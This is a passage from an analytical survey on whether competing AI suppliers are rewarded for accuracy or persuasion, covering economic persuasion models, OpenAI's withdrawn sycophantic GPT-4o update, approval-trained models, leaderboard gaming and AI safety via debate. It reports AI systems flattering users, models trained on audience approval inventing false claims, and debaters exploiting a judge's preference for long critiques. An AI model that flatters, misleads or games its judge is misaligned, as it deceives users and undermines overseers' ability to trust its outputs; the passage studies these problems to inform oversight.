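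Uniform assistants work well under stricter conditions, in which suppliers want users to do well, differ only in whose welfare they care about most, and can reveal everything they know. Even then, adding a new user can leave existing users worse off. In one example, a supplier wants the new user to stay uninformed, so it stops informing its existing user, whose payoff falls from 1 to two-thirds. With personal assistants, existing users keep their guarantee when a new user joins.

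This is consistent with the case for spillover protection because the two arguments concern different users. Ann and Ben each know how good every assistant would be for them and can leave one that serves them badly, so neither needs other users to protect them. A credulous user can't judge assistants this way, so she is still safer with a uniform assistant that also has to satisfy careful users.

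### Picking the better-informed system

Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, analyse a choice closer to an RLHF comparison. A judge hears one answer from a system with access to the truth and one from a system with no information. She wants to pick the informed system, and each system is rewarded for being picked. She also has her own rough estimate of the truth.

Suppose the answer is a drug's risk on a scale from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. The judge knows the maximum error of her own estimate, so she can rule out any answer outside that margin. In the best equilibrium for her, the informed system reports the true value, and the uninformed one generates answers with the same overall distribution as the true ones. The results depend on how much she knows.

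| Largest possible error in her own estimate | Chance that she picks the informed system | Chance that she learns the answer for certain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 67% | 33% |
| 2.5 points | 79% | 58% |
| 0.5 points | 95% | 90% |

A pharmacist would therefore pick the informed system more often than the woman would. The informed system is honest with both of them, so even a non-expert receives a true answer, but only an expert can reliably recognise it.

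This honesty depends on what the judge does when both answers fall within her margin and she has no reason to prefer either. If she tossed a coin, the uninformed system would do best to give middling answers, which are the most likely to seem plausible, and the equilibrium would break down. Hörner and Onuchic show that she can prevent this by favouring the answer further from the middle of the scale. Under one such rule, if her estimate could be off by 2.5 points, she would pick the more extreme answer 50% to 83% of the time, depending on how extreme it was.

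A judge loses nothing by favouring extreme answers, but doing so doesn't help her with her current choice either, so it is unclear why real raters would do it. Cheng's participants preferred an AI that agreed with them. A credulous judge who follows the same preference in doubtful cases rewards the uninformed system for telling her what she already believes.

Reputation can also weaken the comparison. Suppose the judge is 75% sure beforehand which system is informed, and her own estimate is accurate to within 1.25 points. She then picks the system she favours whenever its answer is plausible, regardless of the other system's answer. If the favoured system is uninformed, it can still be picked by keeping its answers moderate.

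The best equilibrium is also only one of several. In another, neither answer is informative and the judge picks at random. The theoretical model assumes that exactly one system knows the truth, but in RLHF both answers often come from the same language model and may both be wrong. Answers in the theoretical model are just numbers, so neither system can win by sounding more confident.

### Competing interpretations of the same facts

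Persuaders don't always need to hide or invent facts. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) consider persuaders who offer different interpretations of facts the listener already has. The listener chooses the interpretation that makes those facts most likely.

Their main example is an investor deciding whether to back an entrepreneur's sixth company. The first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. All six companies actually have the same chance of success, but the investor doesn't know what that chance is and starts by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The entrepreneur tells her that only the last three companies count, because he learned from his failures.

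To compare the interpretations, write h for the record and m for an interpretation. The investor scores m by

Pr(h | m) = ∫ π_m(h | θ) dμ₀(θ),

where π_m(h | θ) is the probability that m gives to the record when the chance of success is θ, and μ₀ is her starting belief about θ. The true interpretation gives the record a probability of 1.7%, and the entrepreneur's gives it 8.3%. His fits five times better, so she adopts it and raises her estimate of the sixth company's chances from 57% to 80%.

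His story fits so well because he chose where to divide the record after seeing it, and the investor doesn't allow for this. A longer record could make things worse by giving him more places to divide it. Wrong interpretations have the greatest advantage when the facts contain a lot of chance variation, because the true interpretation then explains them poorly.

A rival who opposes the investment can offer an interpretation that fits even better, by claiming that special circumstances made all five results inevitable. Under that interpretation, the record had a probability of 100%, but an investor who accepts it can no longer use the record to predict how the sixth company will do.

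| Interpretation | Probability of the record | Estimated chance that the sixth company succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of success never changed (true) | 1.7% | 57% |
| The entrepreneur learned from his failures | 8.3% | 80% |
| Special circumstances made every result inevitable | 100% | 50% |

The investor is back at the 50% she started with. The rival has saved her from the inflated 80%, but she also misses what she could have learned from the record. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition generally tends to have this effect, because it favours interpretations that make the facts look unsurprising, and unsurprising facts give people little reason to change their minds.

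An honest adviser who wants the investor to arrive at 57% may do better with a false story that leads there and fits the record closely, because the investor will believe a better-fitting story over the true one. Persuaders are also more effective when they can send each listener a private, tailored message, since people with different starting beliefs find different stories convincing. Personal AI assistants are well suited to sending such messages.

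The investor sees all the facts and compares the stories fairly, but she is credulous in that she can't produce a story of her own and doesn't ask how the persuaders arrived at theirs. The researchers report that their main results still hold when listeners apply a stricter standard of fit to biased persuaders.

Milgrom and Roberts reach a more optimistic conclusion partly because the buyer in their model knows how to interpret the evidence. An AI assistant usually supplies both the evidence and the explanation. A pharmacist could explain how ibuprofen affects the kidneys herself, so she should depend less on an assistant's explanation.

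### Products that look good at first

*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) models a platform that repeatedly chooses which of several products to show a user. The user gradually learns how good a product is by using it. Some products are "glossy", meaning they seem better than they are for a while, and AI lets the platform predict which products will be glossy.

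When the gloss fades quickly, the platform's knowledge helps the user, because the platform profits more by steering her towards good products. When the gloss lasts, the platform can profit by showing her glossy, low-quality products. By the time she discovers one product's faults, the platform can offer her another. The user learns from her own experience but doesn't ask why the platform chose a particular product for her.

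More choice can make this worse. If 5% of products are poor but keep looking good, a platform with 10 products has a 40% chance of having at least one of them, and a platform with 100 has a 99% chance. A larger catalogue probably contains more good products too, but the platform decides which ones she sees.

This model has only one platform, so it isn't evidence that more suppliers would lead to more manipulation. A rival might win the user by showing her better products. But she would first have to discover that they were better, and gloss that hides a product's flaws for a long time delays that discovery. Medical advice can have this kind of gloss when its harm is slow to appear.

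### What the user must be able to judge

In all the hopeful models, the user has some way of knowing how far to trust a supplier's statements. In Bayesian persuasion and in the markets that Collina and colleagues describe, she knows how each assistant behaves. Hörner and Onuchic's judge knows how informed and uninformed systems behave, even though she doesn't know which is which. Milgrom and Roberts's credulous buyer doesn't need to know how sellers behave, because nobody can forge evidence and a rival will supply whatever is missing. The investor and the platform's user lack both this knowledge and these safeguards.

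The difference matters most when the user tests several assistants and picks one. Suppose a non-expert and an expert each try three assistants and choose the one whose answers they approve most often. Both approve every correct answer and some wrong ones.

| Assistant | Correct answers | Non-expert's false positive rate | Non-expert's approval | Expert's false positive rate | Expert's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
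| X | 90% | 50% | 95% | 10% | 91% |
| Y | 80% | 80% | 96% | 20% | 84% |
| Z | 75% | 90% | 97.5% | 30% | 82.5% |

If only X and Y are available, the non-expert picks Y, which is less accurate. When Z enters the market, she switches to it and gets wrong answers even more often. She rewards answers she approves of but can't check, and competition has given her more of them. The expert picks X both times, although she also accepts some mistakes.

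A supplier would therefore work on accuracy to win the expert's business, but might do better to work on persuasion to win the non-expert's. The non-expert could avoid this problem by using whichever assistant the expert chose, as long as it gave them both the same answers.

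## In practice, what are competing AI suppliers rewarded for?

In theory, competition rewards accuracy when users can judge an assistant's answers, and persuasion when they can't. Suppliers rarely reveal which of these pressures decided a particular release. OpenAI came close to doing so in spring 2025, when it explained why it had released and then withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that flattered users.

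### The update that test users liked

The new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

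A small change in weighting can change which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose a plain answer scores 1 point higher on the main signal and a flattering answer scores 2 points higher on clicks. If clicks make up a quarter of the total reward, the plain answer still leads by 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 points. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points.

The automated tests OpenAI ran before releasing the update gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users with the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talked with the model reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison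 (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and user data over the experts.

These experts were experienced designers of model behavior, so their expertise was in how the assistant should act rather than in subjects like medicine or law. They hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. A vague doubt is easy to overrule when user metrics look good. The experts might have had more influence if they could have said what was wrong, or if OpenAI had let them stop a release.

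OpenAI began releasing the update to users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Users had therefore approved of the update in a small test and helped to end it within days of its release. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. People who enjoy one flattering reply may be less pleased by the tenth, or may change their minds when they see the absurd replies others received. Because OpenAI restored the old version for everyone, the people who complained also protected those who had enjoyed the flattery, which is an example of spillover protection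 in a real market. But flattery is easy to notice, and an equally widespread mistake about ibuprofen, delivered in the usual tone, might have drawn no complaints.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, take its experts' impressions more seriously and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But it planned to let users choose between several personalities, which could weaken the protection that complaints provide, because a supplier can fix one personality without changing the others.

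### Training models to win an audience

OpenAI had added users' approval to a mixture of rewards, whereas El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models only to win over an audience. In three contests, the models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Each model worked from a real product description, candidate biography or news article, and had instructions to stay truthful.

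For each item, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, commented on both and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, it learned to imitate whichever message the majority preferred. In a method they call text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments, which could teach it which parts of a message people liked. The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on new items, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content.

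The table gives the results of text feedback for the two small models in the experiment, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference.

| Contest | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with false claims before training | Messages with false claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
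| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior also became more common.

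The paper's summary makes the tradeoff between competitive success and honesty look more clear-cut than it was. It pairs a "6.3% increase in sales" with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure means that the model's win rate was 6.3 percentage points above 50%, and the two figures come from different training methods. The summary's election figures combine results from different models. The summary also reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which was an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts.

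Deception and win rates also didn't always rise together. After training, Llama won more often on social media while making fewer false claims. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen misrepresented products 57% more often but gained less than a tenth of a percentage point in sales contests. Training on approval usually made these models less truthful, but they may not have won approval because of their false claims.

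El and Zou's one test on people supports this reading. Participants compared sales pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback, and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. Training had added only about three misleading pitches per thousand, far too few to explain that lead. Most of the extra appeal probably came from changes that GPT-4o didn't label as misrepresentation, such as livelier writing.

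The main weakness of the experiment is its audience. The simulated shoppers saw only the pitches, not the product, so they couldn't have known that the claim about the watch case's silicone was false. Nobody returned the case or wrote a bad review, and no rival exposed the claim. The contests therefore resemble a market in which every customer is credulous. The models also worked for sellers and politicians, whereas a company that supplies an assistant needs the people who read its answers to keep using it.

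### How much agreement do people want?

Experiments with real users give a better idea of what an assistant's supplier gains from flattery, but their results seem to conflict.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation and discuss it with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, another stayed neutral and a third challenged them. When asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

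Sycophancy remained appealing in another of their experiments, in which people held 12 conversations with a single version of the assistant over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic version consistently found the conversations more helpful, and felt more understood as the weeks went on. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction will reduce flattery only if people tire of it, and these people didn't. However, they reported being slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who had used the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A supplier that looked only at ratings of its assistant would miss this difference.

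*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* describes an experiment in which people did not prefer a more sycophantic chatbot. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to share. They made some alone, some with an ordinary chatbot and some with a chatbot told to make them feel confident about whatever they were inclined to do. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower for usefulness and enjoyment, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a later decision, although this difference could easily be due to chance. The model mattered more, since people were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o.

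The researchers also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it. About two-thirds were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the chatbot told to build confidence. Sycophancy showed no clear upward trend after 2024. At the slight rate of increase the researchers measured, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the confidence-building chatbot.

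People dislike extra sycophancy, but they might not welcome less of it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested both more and less sycophancy using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. They first asked each version factual questions and repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer. The objective version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Without this pressure, all four were about equally accurate.

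Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions. They rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction. Compared with the ordinary version, people trusted it less and gave it a lower average satisfaction rating (3.76 out of 5, against 4.41). The two sycophantic versions' ratings didn't differ significantly from the ordinary version's.

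| Experiment | Subject | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal situations | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging | Most people chose the sycophantic version |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Economic decisions | Ordinary and more sycophantic | People slightly preferred the ordinary version |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy questions | Objective, ordinary and two sycophantic | People rated the objective version lowest and the rest about equally |

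These results may be compatible, because the researchers compared sycophancy with different things. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o draft the neutral version's replies and then remove any affirming language, which made that version less agreeable than anything most people use. In the study of economic decisions, the researchers started from an ordinary chatbot that was already sycophantic. All of the results would make sense if approval rises until an assistant is about as agreeable as current commercial ones, then levels off.

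The topics could also explain the difference. Someone describing a troubled friendship may want sympathy, while someone choosing an investment has money at stake and more reason to want useful arguments. In the economic experiment, people were more likely to ask for the AI's help on questions with a correct answer and less likely to on moral ones. None of the three experiments offered the same versions for both personal troubles and economic decisions, so it isn't clear how much the topic matters.

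If approval levels off in this way, suppliers have little reason to make assistants more sycophantic but could lose users by making them less so. There is weaker evidence that suppliers would lose users by making assistants more accurate. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in debates with no correct answer, so their participants never saw the objective version get something right that another version got wrong. They also point out that people may have disliked how the objective version expressed disagreement, not the disagreement itself. A tactful assistant that held to the facts might win more approval.

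### Expectations and ratings

Ratings also depend on what people have heard about a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six models from OpenAI or Anthropic after reading a page that supposedly described it. The description was accurate for a third of the participants. The rest read about a stronger or weaker model from the same company. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might have believed it was GPT-5.

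Before starting, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. Both groups then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms, which narrowed the gap in ratings but didn't close it. GPT-5's scores for the work depended on which model people had actually used, not on how it had been described.

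People's opinions of the model improved when it met their expectations or left them more confident in their own ability to do the task. The quality of their finished work didn't predict the change. A supplier could therefore earn better ratings by managing expectations or making users feel capable, without improving its model. However, people reported their own expectations, confidence and opinions, so a good mood might have raised all three. The tasks were also creative, which made quality hard to judge. People might have paid more attention to performance when checking a calculation.

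Morabito and colleagues argue that the preference votes behind public leaderboards may reflect expectations as much as quality. This concern applies less to Arena, where visitors vote without knowing which models they are comparing. But a high ranking creates expectations among customers who later choose a model by name, so how suppliers reach that ranking matters.

### Trying many versions on a leaderboard

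Suppliers could privately test several versions of a model on Arena and publish only the result they liked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies benefited from this practice, and counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. It argues that selective publication biased the rankings.

Part of the bias comes from luck. If 27 versions are equally good, but each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. This advantage would fade if Arena kept collecting votes after the release and ignored the earlier ones.

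The other advantage comes from real differences between the versions, so more votes wouldn't remove it. A company that tries 27 versions can release the one that voters like most. They may like it because it is the most accurate, or because it is the friendliest or most confident. As in Shapira and colleagues' experiment with reward models, choosing from more options amplifies whatever the score favours. If voters judged on charm, the leaderboard would reward companies for testing many versions to find the most charming one.

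Companies also received unequal amounts of data from Arena. In one test, additional Arena data improved a model's performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from Arena's own users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* treats this as a sign that companies can learn to do better on Arena without making their models better overall. A test on questions unlike Arena's would show how much of the improvement carries over.

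A leaderboard could try to correct for presentation. Write r(A) and r(B) for the ratings of two models, and x_A and x_B for a measurable feature of their answers, such as length. The usual Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ(x_A − x_B)),

where γ is the effect of that feature on votes, estimated from all the comparisons on the site. Suppose model A wins 70% of its contests with model B, which would normally give it a lead of 0.85 points, and its answers are typically 100 words longer. If 100 extra words are worth 0.3 points, A's corrected lead is 0.55 points, and it would be expected to win 63% of contests between answers of equal length.

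This correction can adjust for length, headings and bullet points because a computer can count them. It can't remove the effect of a neat but half-true explanation, like the one in the ibuprofen answer, unless someone finds a way to measure that too. It may also penalise models whose answers are long because they include necessary warnings.

Another option is to rank models using only experts' judgements. Arena's separate ranking uses prompts from expert contributors, which should make the questions harder and more realistic. But the person voting may not be able to check the answer to a hard question, especially one outside her field. Even qualified voters might not change the order much when only a few models are being ranked, as Jha found with six.

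### Users with several assistants

Customers could punish inaccuracy without a leaderboard if they compared assistants themselves, and many seem able to. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users in late 2025 for *Beyond Benchmarks*. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about their usage, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months, and more than half had used three or more.

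These users were far from typical. The researchers recruited them mainly through technology forums and professional networks, and about four in five used AI every day or almost every day. They used an average of 2.8 assistants each. Awan and colleagues also cite an early 2025 survey of nearly 2,000 American technology workers, in which 82% used ChatGPT, 29% used Gemini and 16% used Claude. Since 91% used some language model, those who did used about 1.4 of these three assistants on average. Including other assistants would raise that figure, but the comparison suggests that the forum users were unusually willing to try several. People outside the technology industry may use fewer than the surveyed workers did.

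People who use two assistants don't necessarily check one against the other. Someone might use Claude for programming and ChatGPT for recipes and never ask them the same question. If she did ask both about ibuprofen and they disagreed, she would know that at least one was wrong but not which. Even if they agreed, both could be wrong.

The respondents did care about accuracy. Their two most common complaints were that assistants invented information and that they refused to discuss certain subjects, and people who used Claude tended to choose it for the quality of its answers. But people chose ChatGPT for its interface, DeepSeek because others recommended it, and Grok for its looser rules on content. A supplier can compete on any of these without making its answers more accurate.

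Habit may also protect suppliers. People whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had switched to it from a competitor, though those who switched may have been harder to please. The survey found no clear difference in satisfaction between Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, even though they performed differently on standard tests. Either these differences didn't affect the respondents' everyday tasks or the respondents didn't notice them. If they didn't notice, a supplier would gain little from being more accurate.

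### Evaluators who depend on suppliers

Customers who can't compare assistants themselves might rely on a professional evaluator. But evaluators need funding, and the suppliers they test have plenty of money. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market to study how evaluators' choices affect everyone else. The market has six AI suppliers, an evaluator, a regulator, investors, news media and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models plan what the suppliers, investors and regulator do each month, and in others, they follow fixed rules.

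In one version of the market, the evaluator charges suppliers for each model they submit. Suppliers can pay for several attempts, publish the best score and buy early access to tests. Rich suppliers may then buy more attempts, investors may mistake their higher scores for quality, and the new investment may make those suppliers richer still. Dave and colleagues raise this possibility for the evaluators Arena and Scale.

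The simulation included only a small comparison, which didn't settle how the fees affect market concentration. The effect went in opposite directions depending on whether language models or fixed rules did the planning. The result evidently depends on how suppliers react to the fees, which the simulation can't show because their reactions are built into it as assumptions.

Their main experiment instead examined whether evaluators should keep their tests secret so that suppliers can't train for them. They measured the gap between each test's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched the test. When language models did the planning, secrecy reduced the gap on 10 of 13 tests but widened it on the other three, including tests of medical and legal reasoning.

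The medical test got worse because its secret version didn't measure quite the same mix of abilities as the public one. Suppose a supplier scores 50 on medical knowledge and 70 on general reasoning. If the public test weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, the supplier's score is 0.65 × 50 + 0.35 × 70 = 57. If the secret questions happen to depend equally on both, the score rises to 60, although the supplier knows no more medicine. In the simulation, suppliers had already invested more in reasoning than in knowledge because the whole set of tests rewarded it, so the secret medical test gave them too much credit for reasoning. Dave and colleagues chose the weights themselves and don't claim that any real medical test has this flaw.

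The simulated customers are also better judges than many real users. Published scores influence which supplier they choose, but their satisfaction depends only on how well that supplier's true abilities meet their needs. A large gap between scores and satisfaction is therefore a reliable warning that the scores are misleading. In a real market, a confident wrong answer could raise both the score and the customer's satisfaction, so the gap could stay small even as the advice got worse.

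## What helps a non-expert resist a persuasive output directly?

If neither raters nor the market has removed the mistake, the woman who asked about ibuprofen must decide what to do with a fluent, wrong answer. A second AI could still help by arguing against the answer or privately warning her about it. A notice that the assistant may be biased could also help, as could a short course she had already taken on how such systems work.

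Any of these measures might stop a non-expert from following bad advice only by making her distrust all advice. Suppose she accepts 90% of an assistant's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, a gap of 30 points. A warning then makes her reject a third of the answers she would otherwise have accepted. She now accepts only 40% of the wrong answers, which looks like protection, but she also accepts only 60% of the correct ones, and the gap shrinks to 20 points. If four in five of the assistant's answers are correct, the share of her judgements that are right falls from 80% to 60%. An experiment that measures only how often people resist a persuader can't distinguish this distrust from better judgement.

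### How debate is meant to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate before a human judge. Each AI answers the same question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the AI that gave the most true, useful information. Only the winner is rewarded, so each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The debates were meant to provide a better training signal, and a trained assistant could later answer without debating. But a user could also read a debate before deciding what to believe.

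Write H for the judge's verdict on a question q, where 1 means that she accepts the proposed answer. An adviser with no opponent succeeds if

there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1,

where x is any argument it could make. With an opponent, the argument must survive every reply y:

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

The fluent answer about ibuprofen passes the first test because the woman finds it convincing. It fails the second if hearing about ibuprofen's effect on the kidneys would change her mind. The opponent has to find that missing fact for her, and Wojtowicz's work suggests that finding it is the hard part.

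However, a correct answer also fails the second test if some misleading reply would change her mind. Debate therefore relies on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

In some cases, a debate between two AIs can be proved to let a non-expert judge catch a false claim she couldn't check alone. Suppose one AI, Alice, gives a total for the prime numbers below a million. The judge can't count them, but she can add, and she can check whether a single number is prime. Alice must also give the number of primes in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too, and the opposing AI, Bob, identifies which. Alice then splits that half in two, and the process repeats. After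 about 20 rounds, a wrong total will have led Alice to a false claim about a single number, which the judge can check. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, a judge who can make only quick checks could in theory settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many board games. With one adviser, she could settle only problems in NP, whose answers are quick to check.

Medical questions are harder to divide up this way, and they depend on evidence. Irving and colleagues note that debate requires evidence the debaters can't fake, since arguing about a coin toss is useless if the judge never sees the coin. In their small test, two AI agents revealed pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit to a simple program that had to identify it. With six pixels, the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. For the woman, a sentence in the leaflet that came with the tablets might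 serve the same purpose as a pixel.

### Early experiments with text

The first experiments on written questions had mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates about passages from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used, didn't make judges more accurate. When Michael and colleagues (2023) gave debaters a passage hidden from the judge, debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate had this advantage when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did.

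By 2024, language models had become good enough for their debates to help weaker judges. Khan and colleagues found that making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. By contrast, Wen and colleagues' training made a model's arguments more misleading, but that model had no opponent. When both sides become more persuasive, the side defending the truth may gain more because the passage under debate gives it better material. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some support for this. Its models argued most persuasively for positions they already held, which helps the judge only when those positions are correct.

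Part of the benefit in these experiments came from the hidden passage. A debater who quotes it gives the judge information she couldn't get otherwise, which would help her even if the arguing didn't. In another experiment from 2024, also led by Kenton, judges had the same information as the debaters, and debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judges answer the question themselves.

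### Debate compared with a single adviser

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest comparison using human judges. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In another 448, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. The judges could question the AIs, which could cite scientific sources.

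Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. But the single adviser did change many people's minds. Readers can calculate from the published figures how often people agreed with an AI that was right and with one that was wrong.

| Stage | Agreed with the AI that was right | Agreed with the AI that was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
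| Before hearing a single adviser | 62% | 39% | 23 points |
| After hearing a single adviser | 84% | 63% | 21 points |
| Before a debate | 63% | 37% | 26 points |
| After a debate | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

A single adviser raised agreement by 22 or 23 points whether it was right or wrong, so people became no better at telling truth from falsehood. Debate widened the gap between agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones by 14 points.

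On these figures, an adviser could still leave people better informed than a debate if it were right more than about 70% of the time, as today's assistants probably are on many everyday questions. But an overseer would be better off with the debate, because people's false positive rate after a debate was less than half the rate after wrong advice from an AI.

Debate's advantage over a single adviser was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. People also judged their own reliability better after debates. Their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the truth, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser (lower is better). Someone who said "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better than people did after hearing a single adviser.

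Carro and colleagues ran a newer test with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 people across several formats. The claims concerned unfamiliar science and technology, including supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

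This supports debate less strongly than it first appears to. Each question had two possible answers, so people who started at 41% would have moved up towards 50% even if the debate had merely confused them into guessing. Based on the percentages, probably about 92 people judged debates and about 80 heard a single adviser. With groups that small, 57.6% accuracy after a debate isn't clearly better than guessing, or than the 48.8% after hearing one adviser.

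Carro and colleagues' findings about confidence and voting are more useful for an organisation. When they grouped judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy. Of the people who judged debates alone or before a discussion, 61.3% were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74.0% were right. A hospital could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to a pharmacist, although at that accuracy about a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

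### When presentation sways the judge

A debate also gives each side a chance to win through rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI debaters argue over who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. In some versions, one side used a rhetorical trick: repeatedly returning to an early piece of information, arguing at greater length, using professional-sounding jargon or slipping in logical fallacies. The side using the trick sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

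Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. Taken together, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. The experiment was too small to show whether any particular trick worked. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average attempt at a trick would probably have less effect.

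The opponent also couldn't respond to the trick, because the researchers rewrote only the speeches of the side using it to keep the comparison clean. In a live debate, the opponent could have pointed out the fallacy or translated the jargon, which is what debate is supposed to encourage. The experiment shows that judges are easily swayed by tricks that go unanswered. It doesn't show how much an alert opponent would help, or whether the effects would cancel if both sides had learned the same tricks.

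Training can teach an AI debater to exploit a judge's biases. At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to attack its own solutions, with a weaker AI as the judge. In early runs, the attacks grew longer and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer critiques. When the researchers limited critiques to 150 words, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer in training with a critic than in training without one. However, some valid criticisms need more space. The researchers had also found the judge's bias by comparing its verdicts with known answers, which they wouldn't have had for many questions outside mathematics.

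### A private warning during the conversation

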